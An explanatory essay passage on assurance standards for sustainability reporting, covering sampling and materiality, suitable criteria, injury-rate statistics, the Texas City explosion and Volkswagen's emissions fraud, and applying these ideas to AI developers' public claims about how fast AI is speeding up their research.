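The standard gives no formula and sets no numbers, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose inherent risk is 0.8 and control risk is 0.5. The chance that the dairy's figure contains a material error when the practitioner arrives is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If reasonable assurance means an engagement risk of 5 percent, the practitioner can accept a detection risk (the chance of missing a material error that is present) of 0.05 / 0.4 = 12.5 percent. If limited assurance means an engagement risk of 20 percent, the practitioner can accept a detection risk of 0.2 / 0.4 = 50 percent.

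Detection risk determines how many records to check. Suppose the practitioner can tolerate at most 5 percent of the dairy's fuel records being wrong. If exactly 5 percent are wrong, a record drawn at random has a 95 percent chance of being right, and a sample of n records has a chance of about 0.95^n of containing no errors. The practitioner wants this chance to be no higher than the detection risk:

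- at 12.5 percent, n must be at least ln 0.125 / ln 0.95 ≈ 40.5, so 41 records;
- at 50 percent, n must be at least ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5, so 14 records.

These sizes are enough only if every record in the sample is correct. If the practitioner finds an error, they must investigate its cause and project it onto the records they did not check. A record they can't check by any suitable means counts as an error. These rules are the same at both levels, although a reasonable assurance engagement may need the larger sample.

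The company's controls can matter as much as the level of assurance. The table keeps inherent risk at 0.8 and varies control risk.

| Control risk | Detection risk allowed for 5% engagement risk | Records to check | Detection risk allowed for 20% engagement risk | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (good controls) | 31.25% | 23 | no limit | none |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 41 | 50% | 14 |
| 1.0 (no working controls) | 6.25% | 55 | 25% | 28 |

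A limited engagement at a company without working controls requires checking 28 records, more than the 23 required for a reasonable engagement at a company with good controls. The top right cell shows why nobody should apply the formula mechanically. With good controls, the risk of a material error is already only 16 percent, so the formula gives a sample of zero, but a practitioner who checked nothing would have no basis for a conclusion.

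None of these samples would reveal the leased plant. Its invoices are not among the records the practitioner samples, so all 41 could be correct while the total is a tenth too low. To catch an omission, the practitioner must start from a different list, such as the property register, and check that the emissions figure includes each plant. Gathering more evidence doesn't help if it is the wrong kind. For example, a practitioner could recheck all 130 answers to Anthropic's March 2026 poll and confirm that the median was four without learning whether the respondents had judged their own speed correctly.

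Deliberate errors are harder to find than honest ones, because people may forge documents or agree on a false story. An assurer is more likely to miss them under limited assurance than under reasonable assurance.

### How large an error matters

An error in a number is material if it could change users' decisions. To judge this, the practitioner may set a threshold as a percentage of the reported figure or of a related benchmark. ISSA 5000 doesn't prescribe the percentage. If the practitioner chose 5 percent of 38,000 tonnes, an error of 1,900 tonnes would be material, and the error from the missing plant would be twice that.

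Small errors can add up, so the practitioner also sets a lower working threshold, which the standard calls performance materiality. If three plants each report 700 tonnes too little, each error is well below the 1,900-tonne threshold, but together they make the total 2,100 tonnes too low. A practitioner who looked for errors of 600 tonnes or more at each plant would have a good chance of finding them.

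Materiality is the same at both levels, because it depends on what users need to know. A practitioner giving limited assurance accepts a greater chance of missing a material error, but does not allow the company larger errors.

Whether an error is material depends on its context as well as its size. An error of 400 tonnes would be material if it made a rise in the dairy's emissions look like a fall. A small error could also be material in a figure that decides whether a company has met a target. Users may tolerate a much larger error in a figure for biodegradable waste than in one for radioactive waste.

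Practitioners can't apply a percentage to narrative statements, so they consider how many people the matter affects and how severely, and whether the tone or level of detail is misleading. One example in the standard is a reference to "a large number of companies worldwide" that rests on information about a hundred of them. Another is a claim that numbers have doubled since last year, when the company doesn't disclose how small they were to begin with. A chart can also mislead if its scales exaggerate a change.

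Practitioners can't add up misleading sentences as they add up tonnes, but they can list them and check whether they mislead in the same direction. If the dairy slightly overstates each improvement and plays down each setback, the report as a whole may be materially misstated even though no single sentence is. A developer would have a similar problem if it published an accurate survey result under a headline about research running four times as fast.

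### Uncertain figures and wrong figures

A figure can be very uncertain without being misstated. The dairy, for example, can only estimate how much methane its suppliers' cows produce. Suppose it follows the criteria, uses the best farm data available and reports 300,000 tonnes, with a plausible range of 240,000 to 360,000. The true amount may be far from 300,000, but that uncertainty is inherent in the subject. The practitioner can still give a clean conclusion if the estimate's precision and the dairy's explanation of the uncertainty both meet the criteria.

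Now suppose the criteria require recent data on herds and feed. The dairy has this data but uses a ten-year-old national average instead. The resulting uncertainty comes from failing to apply the criteria, and ISSA 5000 treats it as a possible source of misstatement. The dairy's figure could be misstated even if it fell within the range.

A clean conclusion on an estimate therefore does little to protect a reader who ignores the range. Practitioners must describe significant inherent limitations in a separate section of the report. If too little is disclosed for users to understand the uncertainty, the criteria may be unsuitable. The missing survey details behind Anthropic's fourfold figure would be a serious obstacle to assurance. Choosing limited assurance would not remove it, since criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance.

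### How practitioners word their conclusions

The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) provides model wording from the board's staff. In a clean reasonable assurance report, the practitioner gives the opinion that the company's sustainability report is "fairly presented, in all material respects". In a clean limited assurance report, the practitioner writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that it is not. The practitioner must also summarise the work done in a limited engagement and warn that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have provided.

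Practitioners use the phrase "fairly presented" when the criteria require a fair overall picture, which may mean the company has to disclose more than the specific rules require. If the criteria require only compliance with those rules, the practitioner writes that the company "prepared" the information in accordance with them. The practitioner then need not judge whether the overall picture is fair, but must raise the matter with management if they conclude that it is misleading. A developer that wrote narrow rules for its own speedup figure might prefer this second kind of conclusion, so readers would need to notice which wording the practitioner used.

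A practitioner who can't give a clean conclusion has to modify it. The reason is either a material misstatement that the company has not corrected or a scope limitation that could hide one. Three outcomes are possible:

- **Qualified:** the problem is material but confined, so the conclusion is clean "except for" its effects or possible effects. A fire at one of the dairy's plants might have destroyed the meter logs there.
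- **Adverse:** the information is materially wrong and the effects are pervasive, so the practitioner concludes that it does not meet the criteria. The dairy might refuse to correct errors at most of its plants.
- **Disclaimer:** the practitioner lacks so much evidence that they give no conclusion. The dairy might have kept almost no fuel records.

The IAASB staff's model disclaimer leaves out the summary of work, presumably because a list of completed checks would look reassuring. It also uses "were engaged to conduct" in place of the "conducted" in the other models.

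Qualified conclusions work well for a long report because readers can set one figure aside and use the rest. A speedup claim is often a single number, so a material problem with it would probably leave nothing for the clean part of a qualified conclusion to cover.

A company that expects a modified conclusion can't simply ask for a lower level of assurance. Under ISSA 5000, a lack of evidence for reasonable assurance may not justify a switch to limited assurance, and a wish to remove an awkward figure from the engagement may not justify one either. If the company won't let the practitioner continue on the original terms, the practitioner must withdraw where the law permits.

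### Is limited assurance worth having?

The main argument for limited assurance is that it costs less. In the illustration with a control risk of 0.5, the practitioner checks 14 records instead of 41 and can skip much of the work on internal controls. A quick, inexpensive check is enough for many users, and ISSA 5000 lets practitioners consider users' expectations when deciding how much assurance is meaningful.

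Supporters can also argue that the data are immature, since many companies are new to emissions reporting and keep their figures in spreadsheets with few formal controls. A full evaluation of those controls would be expensive and would largely confirm weaknesses the company already knows about. In a limited assurance engagement, the assurance provider at least traces the figures to the records and follows up signs of a material error while the company builds a better system. Australia's phased timetable fits this reasoning.

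The argument works for weak controls but not for missing records. If the records are too poor to support a clean conclusion, a lower level of assurance won't make one possible. The standard suggests either using agreed-upon procedures or consulting to prepare for a later engagement, or covering only the better-developed areas. A company could use a partial engagement to present only its flattering figures, so the practitioner has to consider whether the selection would mislead users.

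The case against limited assurance is that readers may mistake it for an audit. The rules seem intended to reduce this risk. The assurance report must identify the level of assurance in its title, include the warning about "substantially lower" assurance, and summarize the work in enough detail for users to understand what they are getting. Under the IAASB staff's guidance, practitioners should not embellish that summary or imply that they have obtained reasonable assurance.

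All these safeguards are in the assurance report, which many readers will never open. They are more likely to read in a press release that an independent firm has assured the company's figures. Some companies also put a symbol beside each assured number. ISSA 5000 allows practitioners to use symbols only if the written report is readily available, for example through a link, but readers who don't follow the link learn only that some kind of check was done.

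Even careful readers can't tell from the standard conclusion of a limited assurance report whether the practitioner did barely enough work for the assurance to be meaningful or almost enough for reasonable assurance. They can learn this only from the report's summary of the work, which usually doesn't list everything in the practitioner's plan. A bank with a large loan at stake can ask the dairy for more detail, but members of the public can't.

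Limited assurance is still useful for a figure like the dairy's, where a practitioner can compare invoices with the total. It would be much less useful for a speedup claim based on a staff survey. The most serious errors in such a claim would probably come from what staff assume about working without AI, and a practitioner giving limited assurance doesn't have to test those assumptions unless something else makes the figure look wrong.

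## Suitable criteria, tested on emissions, injury rates and research speed

Before accepting an engagement at either level, a practitioner must decide whether the rules used to calculate the figure are good enough to check it against. If they aren't, the practitioner must ask the client to improve them. If the client can't, ISSA 5000 (Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition) forbids accepting the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it, in which case the report must not refer to the standard. A practitioner who discovers the flaw after starting must consider withdrawing, and can't give a clean conclusion if they continue.

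ISSA 5000 would probably not govern a speedup claim, but ISAE 3000, which probably would, has the same five tests for criteria.

### The five tests

- **Relevance:** the criteria lead to information that helps the intended users make decisions.
- **Completeness:** information that follows the criteria does not omit factors that could affect those decisions.
- **Reliability:** different practitioners who apply the criteria in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
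- **Neutrality:** the information is free from bias.
- **Understandability:** the intended users can follow the information.

Reliability here means only that everyone who applies a rule gets about the same answer, even if the rule measures the wrong thing.

The origin of the criteria affects how closely the practitioner must examine them. If they come from the law, or from a recognised body that consulted openly, the practitioner may presume that they are suitable unless something suggests otherwise. Criteria that a company wrote for itself get no such presumption. According to the IAASB's guide to the standard, a company may choose criteria that flatter it, even unintentionally, and the criteria it writes are more likely to be relevant if the intended users helped to shape them. A company may refine its criteria over time, but a practitioner should be suspicious if every change makes the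 results look better.

Survey figures can pass the tests. In one of the guide's examples, a retailer surveys customers about its reputation. Because only a sample of customers answers, investors may not find the result useful unless the criteria require the retailer to disclose the sample size and selection method. For a staff survey, neutral criteria may have to specify the questions and their wording, and require the company to publish unfavourable answers as well as favourable ones.

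Users must also be able to read the criteria. The company can publish them or include them in its report. The few criteria that everyone already knows, such as how to measure time in hours and minutes, don't need to be published.

### Greenhouse gas emissions

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol does well on all five tests for emissions from fuel that a company burns itself. An environmental research organisation, the World Resources Institute, and a business association, the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, developed it in consultation with companies, governments and campaign groups. A practitioner can therefore normally presume it is suitable.

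A company that applies the Protocol first decides which operations to include. It can count emissions in proportion to its ownership, so a half-owned plant contributes half its emissions. Or it can count all the emissions from operations it controls and none from the rest, defining control in either financial or operational terms. It must disclose its choice and apply it throughout.

That choice determines whether the dairy counts its leased plant's 3,800 tonnes in Scope 1. If the dairy uses operational control and runs the plant itself, it counts them there, and the correct total is 38,000 tonnes. If it uses financial control and has the plant on an operating lease, they move to Scope 3, and the correct total is 34,200. Both figures comply with the Protocol, so a reader comparing two dairies has to know which approach each one used.

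The scopes then sort emissions by source. When a power station burns coal to generate the dairy's electricity, the emissions are Scope 1 for the power station and Scope 2 for the dairy. Two companies can report the same tonne, but they should not both report it as Scope 1.

The dairy's 1.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide per cubic metre of gas is an emission factor. The Protocol provides calculation tools and directs companies to published factors, such as those from national governments, rather than prescribing one number for each fuel. Other gases must also be converted to their carbon dioxide equivalent. A tonne of methane, for example, counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

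Scope 1 emissions from fuel are comparatively easy to assure. An assurer can check the dairy's meter readings against invoices from its gas supplier, which has its own interest in accurate billing. Converting gas use to emissions adds little uncertainty, because the carbon content of pipeline gas varies only slightly.

A company can calculate its Scope 2 emissions in two ways. Suppose the dairy buys 10 million kilowatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits an average of 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Using the grid average, its emissions are 4,000 tonnes. If it also has contracts for enough wind power to cover all its electricity, its emissions based on those contracts are zero. The Protocol requires companies with access to such contracts to report both figures. A practitioner can check each one, but a reader who sees only the zero may not realise that the dairy still draws power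 from the same grid.

Scope 3 is harder because the evidence belongs to other companies. The dairy buys 250 million litres of milk a year. At a national average of 1.2 kilograms of emissions per litre, the milk accounts for 300,000 tonnes. If the farms' records average 1.0 kilogram, it accounts for 250,000 tonnes. The Protocol allows either kind of data, and the difference of 50,000 tonnes is larger than the dairy's Scope 1 total.

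A practitioner who wants to check the farm records has no automatic right to see them. ISSA 5000 suggests finding out whether the company's contracts give access to its suppliers' staff and data, or whether the suppliers have assurance reports of their own. A dairy that buys from hundreds of small farms may have neither to rely on.

Widening what a figure covers can also make good criteria incomplete. The IAASB gives the example of a manufacturer that reports the share of green energy used in its own factories and adds its major suppliers a year later. The original criteria define green energy but don't define "major suppliers" or specify which of the suppliers' sites count. The practitioner must therefore assess the criteria again before accepting the larger engagement. An AI developer that went from reporting on its engineers' code to reporting the speed of its research would face much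 the same problem.

### Injuries and chance

American companies measure workplace safety mainly with the total recordable incident rate:

rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is roughly the percentage of workers injured annually. An injury or illness is recordable if it needs treatment beyond first aid or leads to loss of consciousness, time off, restricted work or a transfer to another job. A building company with four recordable injuries in a million hours of work has a rate of 4 × 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.8.

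The definition comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, and most of it is clear enough for two practitioners to reach the same count. They can check the injury log against clinic records and insurance claims, and the hours worked against payroll records.

The trouble is that a correct rate reveals little about how dangerous the work is. Even if nothing changes at the building sites, luck will produce more injuries in some years than in others. Statisticians commonly model rare events like these with the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of injuries is λ (lambda), the chance of exactly N injuries is λ^N × e^(−λ) ÷ N!. The 95 percent interval covers the values of λ that are reasonably compatible with the four injuries that happened:

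- if λ were 1.09, four or more injuries would occur only 2.5 percent of the time;
- if λ were 10.24, four or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time.

Converted into rates, these limits are about 0.2 and 2.0. The sites' underlying injury rate could therefore be anywhere from just over a quarter of the published 0.8 to two and a half times that figure.

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR*, calculated that a company needs about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work by 150,000 full-time employees, to report an injury rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place. They also compared a company that had seven injuries in 980,000 hours with one that had 24 in six million. The first company's rate is 1.4 and the second's is 0.8, but these records aren't enough to determine which company is safer.

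The same researchers analysed 15 years of monthly figures from ten construction companies to test how well each company's past injury rates predicted later ones. They concluded that the rate was 96 to 98 percent random and that useful predictions needed at least 100 months of data. They also found no association between the injury rate and deaths.

The percentage describes how badly past rates predicted later ones at these ten companies. It doesn't mean that safety measures have almost no effect on injuries. The result on deaths also needs some caution, because deaths are so rare that a real association could be hard to detect. The argument about small numbers is stronger, because it follows from arithmetic and would apply to any company with only a few injuries a year.

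Assurance does not reduce this kind of uncertainty. If the building company left one injury off its log, the correct rate would be 1.0 instead of 0.8. A practitioner would very likely treat a gap of that size as material and insist on a correction. But the corrected figure would have a 95 percent interval from about 0.3 to 2.3, so readers would learn very little more about the danger on site.

Criteria could require companies to publish the interval, but the American formula does not. A practitioner may presume the formula is suitable because it comes from a regulator, but Hallowell's findings are arguably a good reason to question that presumption for all but the largest companies.

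Companies also fail to record some injuries. *Does OSHA's Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation*, from BCSP, a body that certifies safety professionals, cites a 2017 study by Fagan and Hodgson for an error rate of up to 66 percent in injury reporting. Fagan and Hodgson reviewed an OSHA inspection programme in which inspectors found recordkeeping violations at close to half the workplaces they visited. Workers there often did not report injuries for fear of punishment. An unreported injury will not be in the company's log, and perhaps not in clinic records either, so a practitioner who starts from documents will miss it.

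Bonuses can make matters worse. In CSRA (2025), a survey of construction companies by the research alliance that Hallowell directs, 33 percent tied managers' or executives' pay to safety metrics. The others worried that leaders would overreact and that minor injuries would get too much attention.

### What the injury rate missed at Texas City

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. On the recommendation of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, BP set up an independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel examined all five of BP's American refineries and reported in January 2007.

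The Baker panel distinguished personal safety (falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, which cause most recordable injuries) from process safety (leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare but can kill many people at once). The panel found serious weaknesses in BP's process safety, which BP had assumed was acceptable because its injury rates were improving.

The injury rate could not have given much warning. Suppose two refineries each have 16 minor injuries in four million hours every year, which is a rate of 0.8. One is well maintained and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major explosion each year. The other has neglected its equipment and has a 1 in 100 chance. In any year without an explosion, both report 0.8, and even the neglected refinery has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). A practitioner could correctly give reasonable assurance on every one of those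 annual figures without learning which refinery was more likely to explode.

The rate also gives a death the same weight as a cut that needs stitches, and it can leave out some deaths. All 15 people who died at Texas City worked for contractors. Under OSHA's rules, a company records injuries to contractors' employees only if it supervises their daily work, so a refinery could correctly leave contract workers killed in an explosion off its own log.

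The industry needed to measure something other than injuries, because checking BP's injury log more thoroughly would not have solved the problem. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, that defines how to count leaks of dangerous substances above set amounts. Leaks are more common than explosions and more closely connected to the causes of explosions than injuries are, so a plant can learn from them before anyone dies. The leak rate, like the injury rate, is calculated per 200,000 hours worked.

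### Speedup quantities that could have criteria now

Developers report several quantities that can serve as evidence about research speed, and some come from records as good as the dairy's invoices. Merged code is the clearest case. Software teams log every change to their shared code with its author and date, so a practitioner could recalculate a total from the original entries.

The rules for that total can greatly change the result. At a hypothetical lab, 500 people merged 100,000 lines a day in 2024, or 200 lines each. Two years later, 1,500 people merge 2.4 million lines a day, or 1,600 each, an eightfold rise. But 500 of those people are managers and sales staff who now add an occasional line with an AI agent's help. Leaving them out of the average makes the rise twelvefold. A quarter of the 2.4 million lines are in test files generated by a program. Excluding those lines but keeping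 all 1,500 people makes the rise sixfold.

A developer could settle such questions in a page or two of published rules. The rules would have to specify which people, files and projects count, which years to compare, and how to count code that someone deletes a week later. Two practitioners should then get the same number, so the criteria would be reliable. To be neutral, the criteria should probably also require figures for deleted code and for faults, since a lab that writes eight times as much code may be discarding much more of it.

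Relevance is harder to establish and depends on how the developer presents the number. Merged code per person is useful to a reader who wants to estimate research speed and is willing to make further assumptions, as Kwa did. If the developer labelled the same number "productivity", it would be like BP's injury rate, accurate but easy to mistake for a measure of something else. It could also become less informative if managers began to reward merged code, because staff could have their agents produce more of it with almost no effort.

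Looser claims about code would need more precise definitions before they could be checked. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. A practitioner would want a percentage and a rule for deciding who wrote a hundred-line change if an engineer corrected five of the lines.

Counts of AI use would also be fairly easy to define. OpenAI's figure of more than $600 of AI computing a day for the median researcher can be calculated from a usage log and a price list, but the criteria would have to fix the prices. Otherwise, halving prices would make the same work look like half the use. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday would require an agreed definition of a workday for a program that can run all night and in many copies.

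The dates when staff gained access to each new model would be even simpler. Companies normally keep records of who can use which system, and dates are easy to understand. The developer would have to define access, because a model might reach one team in March and most researchers in May, and the March version might be unfinished. Complete criteria would cover models that the company never released. Developers may resist that, since the dates would show competitors how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones.

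A list of dates makes other figures easier to interpret, though it doesn't itself measure speed. Suppose a company's researchers received two successive models 12 months apart, and the models score 150 and 160 on a capability index. Capability grew by 10 points a year. If the company delayed the second model's public release by three months, the release dates are 15 months apart and the growth is 8 points a year. Compared with an earlier pace of 5 points a year, progress is twice as fast by the internal dates and 1.6 times as fast by the release dates.

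### The slope of a capability index

The capability score in the Mythos Preview card comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that version covers about 300 models, and most of its tests are internal. The method, item response theory, comes from school examinations, where pupils who sat different papers need marks on a common scale. In a simple form of it, a model's expected score on a test is

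expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the score rises as capability passes difficulty. The calculation finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so a model doesn't need to take every test.

The method becomes less precise when models are too capable for the tests. With a = 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent, and one more point raises that to 73 percent. If the model is five points above the test, another point raises its score only from 99.3 to 99.8 percent, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide. Most of the tests in Anthropic's index were below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, so its score was especially uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude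 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Anthropic calculated its three ratios by splitting the record at a chosen model and fitting one straight line before it and another after it.

| Model at which the record is split | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
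| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The slope before the split hardly varies, so nearly all the difference comes from the few models after it. With the split at Opus 4.6, the result depends heavily on Mythos Preview's score, the one the tests measured least well.

METR later made its own estimate from Anthropic's data, and put the company's pace of model improvement at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

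A developer could publish criteria for this slope today, naming the tests, the models, the dates and the point of the split. It would have to fix these before seeing the new scores, or it could pick whichever split suited it. A practitioner could then rerun the calculation and confirm the ratio. That would make the figure reliable in the accountants' sense, but the criteria would have selected one of many methods, whose results range from 1.1 to 2.9. They would be relevant only if they also required the developer to publish the results of the main alternatives.

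Secret tests are a further difficulty, because a developer that publishes its internal test questions risks future models training on them. It could instead describe each test and let the practitioner examine the questions. The standard requires users to have access only to the criteria, so the evidence can stay private, as the dairy's gas invoices do. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. That would be compatible with assurance if readers still knew exactly how the figure was defined and calculated.

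Even with good criteria, the slope would not show whether AI or something else, such as more chips, had caused the acceleration.

### Speedup quantities that could not

Suitable criteria can cover only part of a claim based on staff estimates of their own productivity. A claim that the median answer from 130 researchers was four could have suitable criteria, covering the wording of the question, the choice of people and the treatment of missing answers. A practitioner could check it much as they would check the retailer's customer survey. METR (2026), a review of Anthropic's February risk report, describes the company's staff survey as weak evidence because of its sample size, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and people's poor record on questions of this kind. Good criteria could fix all but the last of these problems.

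The respondents' answers could not serve as a measurement of productivity. "Our researchers are four times as productive" is a claim about output, and there is no published rule for working out what a respondent would have produced without AI. Two people who do identical work could give different answers, so the criteria would fail the test of reliability. The criteria would also be incomplete unless they covered work that nobody would have done without AI.

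Criteria for measuring the overall speedup of research are further off. Anthropic's and Redwood Research's estimates of the productivity gain that would double progress differ more than sevenfold. If two practitioners' figures for a dairy's emissions differed by that much, they would conclude that they were using different rules. Measuring the share of progress due to AI also requires an agreed baseline without AI, which does not exist.

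Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold of doubled progress, a criterion that the company wrote itself. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the latest version compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and requires that the increase be plausibly attributable to AI. The criterion is relevant because it addresses the danger that readers worry about. But people could disagree in good faith about how long a "sustained" pace must last, when AI began to contribute "much", and what counts as "plausibly" attributable. In early November 2026, Anthropic said that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, read the public evidence and thought that the company had already crossed it.

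A sharp threshold can also make a true statement misleading. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR calculated 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. That is below 2, but most people who read Anthropic's statement would presumably imagine a much lower number. Neutral and understandable criteria would require the company to publish the estimate and its range, so that readers could see how close the estimate was to the threshold.

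## Greenwashing despite outside checks

A company can choose good criteria, pay for an outside check, publish a clean conclusion and still mislead its readers. Critics then tend to blame assurance in general, although the cause may have little to do with the practitioner's work. At least four different things can go wrong, and the dairy could run into any of them:

- The false statement lies outside the assured scope. The dairy obtains assurance on its Scope 1 emissions, and the same report contains a false claim that all its cartons are recyclable.
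- The company deceives the test. The dairy tampers with its gas meters, so that the boiler logs and the supplier's invoices agree on a figure that is too low.
- The practitioner misses an error it should have found. It has the property register, which lists the leased plant, and never compares it with the emissions figure.
- Readers take the conclusion to cover more than it does. The practitioner correctly gives limited assurance on one figure, and a supermarket advertises "independently verified sustainable milk".

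A broader engagement would have caught the false claim about cartons. The problem with the meters requires someone to measure the gas independently. Regulators can deal with careless practitioners by inspecting their files, and better wording might restrain the supermarket. The remedy therefore depends on which failure occurred, and the best-known case involved more than one.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

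Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. Carmakers can remove most of the NOx from the exhaust, but this makes the car more expensive or less convenient to run. Volkswagen's older diesels sold in America trapped the NOx in a device that used extra fuel to clean itself. The newer ones injected a urea solution, which needs refilling.

American regulators approve a car on the basis of a laboratory test. The car stands on rollers and follows a fixed sequence of speeds for a fixed time, while nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen, the company's software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. If these matched the official test, the software ran the emissions controls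 in full. On the road, it switched to settings that made them much less effective.

The cars therefore met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. American law prohibits such software as a "defeat device". The EPA's notice, announced in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covered four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015.

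### How researchers found the difference

The work that exposed the fraud began in early 2014 as an attempt to show that "clean diesel" technology worked. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, enlisted engineers from West Virginia University, who drove a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 on ordinary roads with portable equipment that measured the exhaust. CARB, the Californian regulator, tested the vehicles in its laboratory.

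*The Volkswagen Scandal* (Blackwelder, Coleman and colleagues, 2016) reports that every vehicle passed in the laboratory, but on the road only the BMW did. There the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The American limit was 0.07 grams per mile, so the Jetta emitted about 1 to 2.5 grams per mile.

The BMW met the limit on the road, which showed that a diesel could do so. The laboratory results made a broken catalyst an unlikely explanation. But the engineers still could not tell why the two Volkswagens behaved differently. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* says their work raised questions that the regulators then pursued.

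Volkswagen at first denied any wrongdoing. In December 2014 it blamed a software glitch and recalled about 500,000 cars in the United States to fix it. CARB tested the repaired cars and found little improvement. CARB's engineers also devised a roller test that repeated one part of the official sequence, and NOx emissions rose as the test went on. It was hard to find an innocent explanation for a car that kept its emissions low only during the official sequence.

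In July 2015 the regulators told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesels unless the cars met the standard. Blackwelder and colleagues recount that by September the company had no explanations left and admitted it had designed the cars to give false results. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to a US Justice Department announcement cited in Georgetown Law's *Revisiting Criminal Culpability Under the Clean Air Act in the Wake of "Dieselgate"*.

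### What PwC had checked

On 11 September 2015, a week before the EPA's notice, Volkswagen announced that the Dow Jones Sustainability Index had again ranked it the world's most sustainable carmaker. *CSR After the Volkswagen Scandal* (Hardyment, 2015) also reports that the company highlighted its top scores for compliance and climate strategy, and names the accounting firm PwC as Volkswagen's assurance provider.

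PwC's engagements covered only part of what Volkswagen published. Volkswagen's *Sustainability Report 2009/2010* (2009) says that PwC inspected the report's choice of themes, the related management processes, and "specific indicators chosen by us". It lists the pages with checked figures and then the exclusions, including fresh water, wastewater, accidents and safety training. To find out whether an accident figure had been assured, a reader had to match page numbers against a paragraph of small print.

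The standard for that work was AA1000AS, from the British organisation AccountAbility. Under it, the practitioner evaluates whether the company follows certain principles, such as reporting on the topics that matter to the people it affects, and can also check the reliability of specified figures. According to a summary of the *Volkswagen AG 2013 Sustainability Report*, PwC gave moderate assurance, the AA1000AS equivalent of limited assurance, on selected information and on adherence to those principles. The *Volkswagen AG 2014 Sustainability Report*, the last before the scandal, also contained a limited assurance report.

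Volkswagen's *Sustainability 2014 at a Glance* (2015), a short version of that report, gives the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars in three regions and the factories' reductions in energy use, waste and carbon dioxide since 2010. It has no figure for the cars' NOx emissions. The full report made much grander statements. No sample of records could confirm one such as "environmental considerations are factored into every decision we make", which Suff quotes with some scorn in *Paul Suff looks at Volkswagen's sustainability report in the light of Dieselgate*.

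On this evidence, the central falsehood, that the diesels were clean, lay outside the figures PwC assured. A wider scope would probably not have exposed the fraud. If Volkswagen had added average NOx per car to its indicators, a practitioner would probably have compared the average with the official test results for each model, and they would have matched. Reasonable assurance would have meant checking more of those results and examining the controls around them. A practitioner would have discovered the fraud only by distrusting the laboratory test and testing cars on the road, and it would have had little reason to do so before 2014.

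*Where Were the Auditors and Attorneys during the Sustainability Charade?*, an article in the accountants' magazine *The CPA Journal*, discusses whether Volkswagen's auditors and lawyers missed chances to prevent the scandal. One possible warning sign was that Volkswagen's sustainability reports mentioned air quality and particulates less and less compared with its competitors' reports, according to an analysis by the data firm eRevalue that Hardyment cites. PwC's engagement covered the choice of topics as well as the figures, so a practitioner might have asked why a company that sold millions of diesels was writing relatively less about air pollution. This is easy to point out in hindsight, and companies drop topics for many innocent reasons. The regulators, who had far more reason to examine exhaust fumes, also missed the software for years.

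Volkswagen also made the checks sound broader than they were. The company states on the contents page of its *Sustainability Report 2011* (2012) that independent auditors and stakeholders checked the topics, the editorial process and "the indicators we chose". In the letter to readers a few pages later, its chairman, Martin Winterkorn, and the head of its works council write that they have "again had this report audited". Someone who read only the letter could have assumed that PwC had audited the whole report.

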